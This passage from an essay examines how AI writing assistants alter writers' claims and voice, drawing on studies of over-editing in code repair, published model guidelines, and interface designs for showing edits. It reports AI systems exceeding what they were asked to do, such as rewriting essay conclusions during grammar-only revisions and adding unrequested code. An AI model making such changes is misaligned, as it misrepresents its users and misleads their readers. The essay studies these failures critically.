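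Readers also act on the impressions they get. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence at a time and let them entrust some of it to a paragraph's author. The researchers would triple that amount, and the author could choose how much to give back. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors whose paragraphs AI had written, and 2.49 pence more where AI had most distorted impressions of the author. They based their trust partly on qualities that the authors' own paragraphs didn't convey, though whether it was misplaced would depend on how much those authors returned.

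The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that we have to make what we say an assertion, because listeners have to take it as one. On this view, sending a text you wouldn't stand behind wrongs its readers, even if every sentence happens to be true. This duty falls on the sender, but an assistant can make it easier to meet by not adding claims the sender has no grounds for, such as a statistic about phones and loneliness that the parent has never seen.

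A label saying that AI helped doesn't meet the duty. Malik and Awan point out that such labels show where a text came from, not whether it still reflects its author's style. The labels don't show whether it reflects the author's views either. A text that was only spell-checked and one with an invented anecdote could both be labeled "AI-assisted". Still, readers sometimes need to know how a text was written. Most employers want to know from an application what the applicant has done, and native-sounding English doesn't mislead them about that. But if the letter also serves as a test of written English, the applicant shouldn't let an assistant write it unless the employer knows.

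In most cases honesty to readers and loyalty to the writer require the same thing. If an assistant adds praise for a keen mind to Grice's lukewarm reference, it misrepresents the teacher's opinion and misleads the philosophy department. The two conflict when the writer wants the reader to believe something false. Editors Canada expects editors to ensure that content isn't misleading or false, and an assistant should accept a similar limit. If an applicant asks it to change "basic French" to "fluent French", the instruction and the intention are both clear. But if the applicant's French is basic, the assistant should decline and explain why, because the employer may assign the applicant calls with French speakers.

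## How assistants can be made more faithful

An assistant will keep a writer's claims by default only if someone builds it to. Developers can include this in the guidance they train their models on, reward it in training, or design the tool so that changes are hard to miss. Users can help by telling the assistant more before it starts.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) publishes the Model Spec, a document of rules and worked examples that it trains its models to follow. The section "Avoid overstepping" covers requests to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text. The model should change only what the user asked it to change. In a conversation, it may point out that something else needs attention. If the output goes straight into another program, the model should do the job without comment.

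OpenAI illustrates the rule with code that finds the smallest number in a list. The user asks for type labels, which show what kind of data each variable holds. The code also has a bug. It starts from 0, so it returns 0 even when every number in the list is larger. The model should add the labels and leave the bug alone, but in a chat it should also mention the bug. A good copy-editor would likewise leave a wrong date in a leaflet unchanged and point it out.

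Other rules cover unclear requests. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If it can't tell what the user wants, it should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask a question where appropriate. But it should avoid trivial questions and assume the user wants roughly what a reasonable person would want.

These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the rules on editing, though both updates included unspecified small changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. For example, gpt-5-mini changed the conclusions of student essays it was supposed to revise only for grammar, which the rule forbids. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how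 well models follow the Model Spec.

The rule is less helpful when the request is "make this sound better". It protects whatever the user didn't ask to change, but the parent writing to the school board hasn't said what "sound" includes. The rule doesn't mention stance or voice, and both of its worked examples are code.

Another example in the Model Spec shows what this can miss. A user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter that is professional but makes clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. The model offers a letter that "communicates gratitude" and explains that the writer has felt limited. OpenAI marks this reply as wrong because the model forgot the user was saving for a house. It doesn't object to the gratitude, which the user never mentioned, or to the change from "tired" to "limited".

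OpenAI also asks for clear, professional prose by default, which a model might take as permission to polish a user's letter. But this default ranks below the rule against overstepping, so the model should follow the rule if they conflict.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and plays a crucial role in Claude's training. It gives only general advice on interpreting requests, which is that Claude should take instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. Anthropic says it wants models to understand the reasons for good behaviour so that they can cope with new situations, whereas rules can work badly if a model follows them too rigidly. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier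 to test, and keeps some for especially high-stakes matters.

A model that followed OpenAI's rule would keep the parent's "for one term", and anyone could check that it had. The rule gives less guidance on "maybe", which affects both how the letter sounds and what it claims. A model using its judgement might notice that "maybe" is ambiguous and ask about it, or decide the parent would be better off without the word. Anthropic's advice about unstated standards doesn't mention stance or voice either, so the result depends on whether Claude counts a writer's doubts among those standards.

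### Telling the model to leave things alone

Users and developers can also ask a model to preserve the original. The closest measurements of how well this works come from computer code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short working programs and asked models to fix them. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew how small a repair could be. Half the programs needed a change to one token, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

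Zhu and colleagues call it over-editing when a model fixes a bug but changes more code than necessary. In one case, changing one line would have been enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Much of the new code guarded against problems that none of the tests covered.

One way to measure over-editing is to count the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the faulty program into the model's version, then divide by the length of the longer of the two. Subtracting the same figure for the minimal repair gives the excess. For example, if replacing one token would fix a 100-token program but the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20.

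Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a request that ended "Fix and complete my function" cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the repairs passed their tests 2.3 percentage points more often. GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting improved most, from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits and hardly changed.

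Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced stylistic change in the personal stories van Nuenen studied by a similar proportion, 32%, but the two measures are too different for a meaningful comparison.

More powerful models didn't reliably edit less. In one family of coding models, excess editing rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Extra reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

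Users can easily instruct an assistant to preserve the original, but they have to think of it. If a developer adds the instruction for everyone, people who want a thorough rewrite will have to ask for one.

### Why prose is harder to check

Zhu and colleagues measured edits only in repairs that passed tests of whether the program worked, so a model could not look faithful by returning broken code unchanged. There is no such test for whether a letter sounds better, so a model that returned every draft unchanged would get a perfect score for preservation.

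The size of an edit is also a better guide to faithfulness in code than in prose. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In 97% of the cases they could decide, they judged the repair with the lower excess more faithful to the original. A small but harmful change to a program will often make it fail a test, whereas replacing "for one term" with "permanently" still leaves a grammatical sentence.

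Researchers could still borrow the method for grammar checks. They could add spelling mistakes to clean letters, ask models to correct only those, and count any other changes. But this wouldn't work for "make this sound better", because nobody knows the smallest edit that would satisfy the request.

### Penalising needless change

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to make smaller repairs. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples, taught it to fix the kinds of fault in the examples but generalised poorly to other faults. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own repairs and training favours those that score well, worked better. On unfamiliar problems, 78% of the repairs passed, with an excess of only 0.050, and the model's general coding ability didn't decline.

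For prose, a developer might score each revision for quality and subtract a penalty for the share of the wording it changes. These invented scores for the parent's letter show what could go wrong:

| Revision | Quality | Share changed | Score with penalty × 2 | Score with penalty × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit, one-term ban | 6.0 | 0.10 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Full rewrite, permanent ban | 8.0 | 0.60 | 6.80 | 5.00 |
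| Parent's wording, but a permanent ban | 6.0 | 0.05 | 5.90 | 5.75 |

The full rewrite scores highest with the smaller penalty, but with the larger one the top score goes to the version that changes the fewest words, which still gets the length of the ban wrong.

Developers need a separate penalty for changing a user's claims and a reliable way to detect those changes, which similarity scores don't provide. If they penalize every change too heavily, the assistant will correct the commas in a muddled letter without making the letter clearer.

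### Learning from the writer's earlier texts

A developer can also give an assistant more evidence about the user. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email tool that lets people save and reuse a tone that worked for a particular person or situation. The tool also learns from their corrections and offers similar ones later with a single click. In an earlier study, one participant said they always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting and wished the software would remember.

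Sixteen people compared the tool with a standard chatbot interface. Its drafts averaged 5.81 out of 7 for quality, against 4.31 for the chatbot's, and reusing saved preferences cut the setup time for later emails by 58.5%. These figures don't show whether the drafts were closer to what people meant.

Saving a tone for each situation at least accounts for the difference between voice and register. The parent can have one setting for writing to the school board and another for writing to a sister.

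An assistant that learns from corrections learns only what people notice. When Baumler and colleagues asked people to make AI drafts sound like themselves, they removed dashes but left in words they seldom used. An assistant that learned from those edits would stop using dashes but keep using those words. People's earlier emails also contain the habits they don't notice, but they may not want a company's software to read all their private emails. As people write more of their emails with an assistant, those emails become worse evidence of how they write without one.

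### Asking before editing

An assistant can ask the parent what "maybe" means in today's letter, which the parent's old emails can't settle. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant that asks questions with one that supplies text. They had 401 people write about things they were grateful for, or write a letter thanking someone. For about half, the assistant asked a question, such as how a friendship had affected their hobby, when they requested one or had stopped writing for 20 seconds. For the rest, it suggested the next words after about a second. When someone had begun a letter to "Baba", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me", which would suit almost any relative.

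People who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own, though some overlooked the questions. People who got suggestions found the tool easier to use. Those who accepted more suggestions rated the experience more highly but felt less ownership and control.

The two assistants differed in timing as well as in what they offered, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. A writer's feeling of ownership also doesn't prove that the letter says what they meant.

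The questions in this experiment helped people find something to say. With a finished draft, an assistant more often needs to know which of two things the writer meant. It should ask only if the answer would make an important difference to the text, because every question takes time. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them used to confirming everything.

Bui and colleagues point out that questions can also steer what people write. "Would you like to sound more confident?" encourages the parent to say yes, while "Are you unsure about the ban, or just being polite?" doesn't favour either answer.

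### Showing what changed

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, built an assistant for people replying to posts in online mental health communities. It divides a revision into separate replacements and insertions. The old words appear struck through in red beside the new ones in green, and the writer can accept, reject or edit each suggestion. Because the tool proposes changes to particular passages, it can't drop a qualifier such as "for one term" from one sentence while improving another.

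Fifteen people who had tried the tool said in interviews that they wanted help without giving up authorship. Their sense of ownership depended on how many of the words were theirs, whether the message came from them, and whether they had the final say. They also expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies people had written alone. Interviews can't measure how often people would catch a changed claim.

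Ordinary tracked changes mark a corrected comma and a permanent ban with the same red line. An assistant could separate them by letting the writer accept all the wording changes at once and asking for a decision on each change to a claim. The parent would then make two or three decisions instead of twenty. General warnings about AI didn't make writers edit more, but a flag next to "permanently" at least shows them where to look.

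The assistant may sort the changes wrongly. If it lists "permanently" as a change of wording, the parent has less reason to check the word than if there were no list.

### Writing first

People can also write their own draft before the assistant helps. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, tested this in a randomised trial in which 550 people replied to vaccine-sceptical posts. One group wrote a draft and had AI rewrite it. Two groups had AI help from the start, one through preset functions (guided) and the other through an open chat like ChatGPT (unguided). The fourth group wrote without AI. Everyone rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

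| Condition | Effective | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft, then AI rewriting | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| Guided co-writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Unguided co-writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| No AI | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |

All three kinds of help made people think their replies were more effective but sounded less like them. Compared with people writing alone, only those with the open chat felt that their replies reflected their real thoughts significantly less well.

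This gives some support to writing a draft first, but it doesn't show that the order matters. Rewriting scored 6.18 and unguided co-writing 5.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guided co-writing did about as well as rewriting, without requiring a draft first. People also judged their own replies after the AI had helped, when their idea of what they meant may already have changed.

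These ratings also don't measure how useful a draft is as a record of what the person originally thought. But writing a draft takes effort, which many people use an assistant to avoid, and some find it very hard. A short note might give them much of the benefit. The parent could write "one term, not sure it'll work, don't blame the teachers" and check the letter against that.

### The phone letter, again

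Suppose the parent pastes in the original letter and asks a more careful assistant to "make this sound better". It returns this:

"Dear members of the board, I'm not totally against phones, but my son stopped talking to his friends at lunch. Maybe the school could try a ban for one term?"

The assistant has added a greeting and made "Maybe try" a full sentence, and it lists both as changes of wording. It has kept "stopped" because "has stopped" would imply to the board that the boy still isn't talking to his friends, which the parent didn't quite say.

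Below the letter, the assistant suggests one change to a claim. The parent could end the last sentence with "and then look at whether it helped". The assistant explains that the addition asks the board for a review, which "try" only implied, and leaves the phrase out unless the parent accepts it. It also asks, "Did you write 'maybe' because you're unsure a ban would work, or to be polite?"

The parent accepts the review and answers that they were being polite. The last sentence becomes "Please could the school try a ban for one term, and then look at whether it helped?" If the parent had been unsure, the assistant would have kept "maybe". Either way, the parent asks for a one-term ban and leaves the board to infer that phones caused the boy's silence.

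A parent who ignores the suggestion and the question and sends the first version may sound more hesitant than they are, but they won't commit to anything new. To get the better version, the parent has to read a few more lines and answer one question.

### Why polish tends to win

The careful letter looks modest beside the earlier one, which called for a permanent ban and ended "Our students deserve better." If raters in preference training often preferred the bold letter, training would push the model back towards bold rewrites, regardless of its published rules. The same preference could lead people to switch from an assistant that edits lightly to one that impresses them.

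There is some direct evidence that writers value effectiveness over voice. In the vaccine experiment, Li and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to post their replies publicly. Willingness was most strongly related to how effective people thought the reply was, with coefficients of 0.36 for replies to posts about statistics and 0.28 for replies to personal stories. The coefficients for whether the reply expressed their real thoughts were 0.10 and 0.11, and an authentic tone was not significantly related to willingness.

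These are correlations, and people with AI help were no more willing to post than people without it. The experiment also measured how writers judge their own replies, not how raters judge other people's. Its results fit the finding by Röttger and colleagues that users accepted AI text less often after the researchers steered the model away from making writers seem extreme. To test raters directly, researchers could show them a draft with two revisions, one plain and accurate and the other polished but with a changed claim, and record which they chose.

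Developers could reduce the problem by asking raters separately which version reads better and which keeps the writer's claims. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, programmers comparing repairs agreed more about which was more faithful (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which was easier to review (0.69). People rating letters could judge some aspects of faithfulness, since anyone with the draft can see that "for one term" is missing, but they would still have to guess what the parent meant by "maybe".
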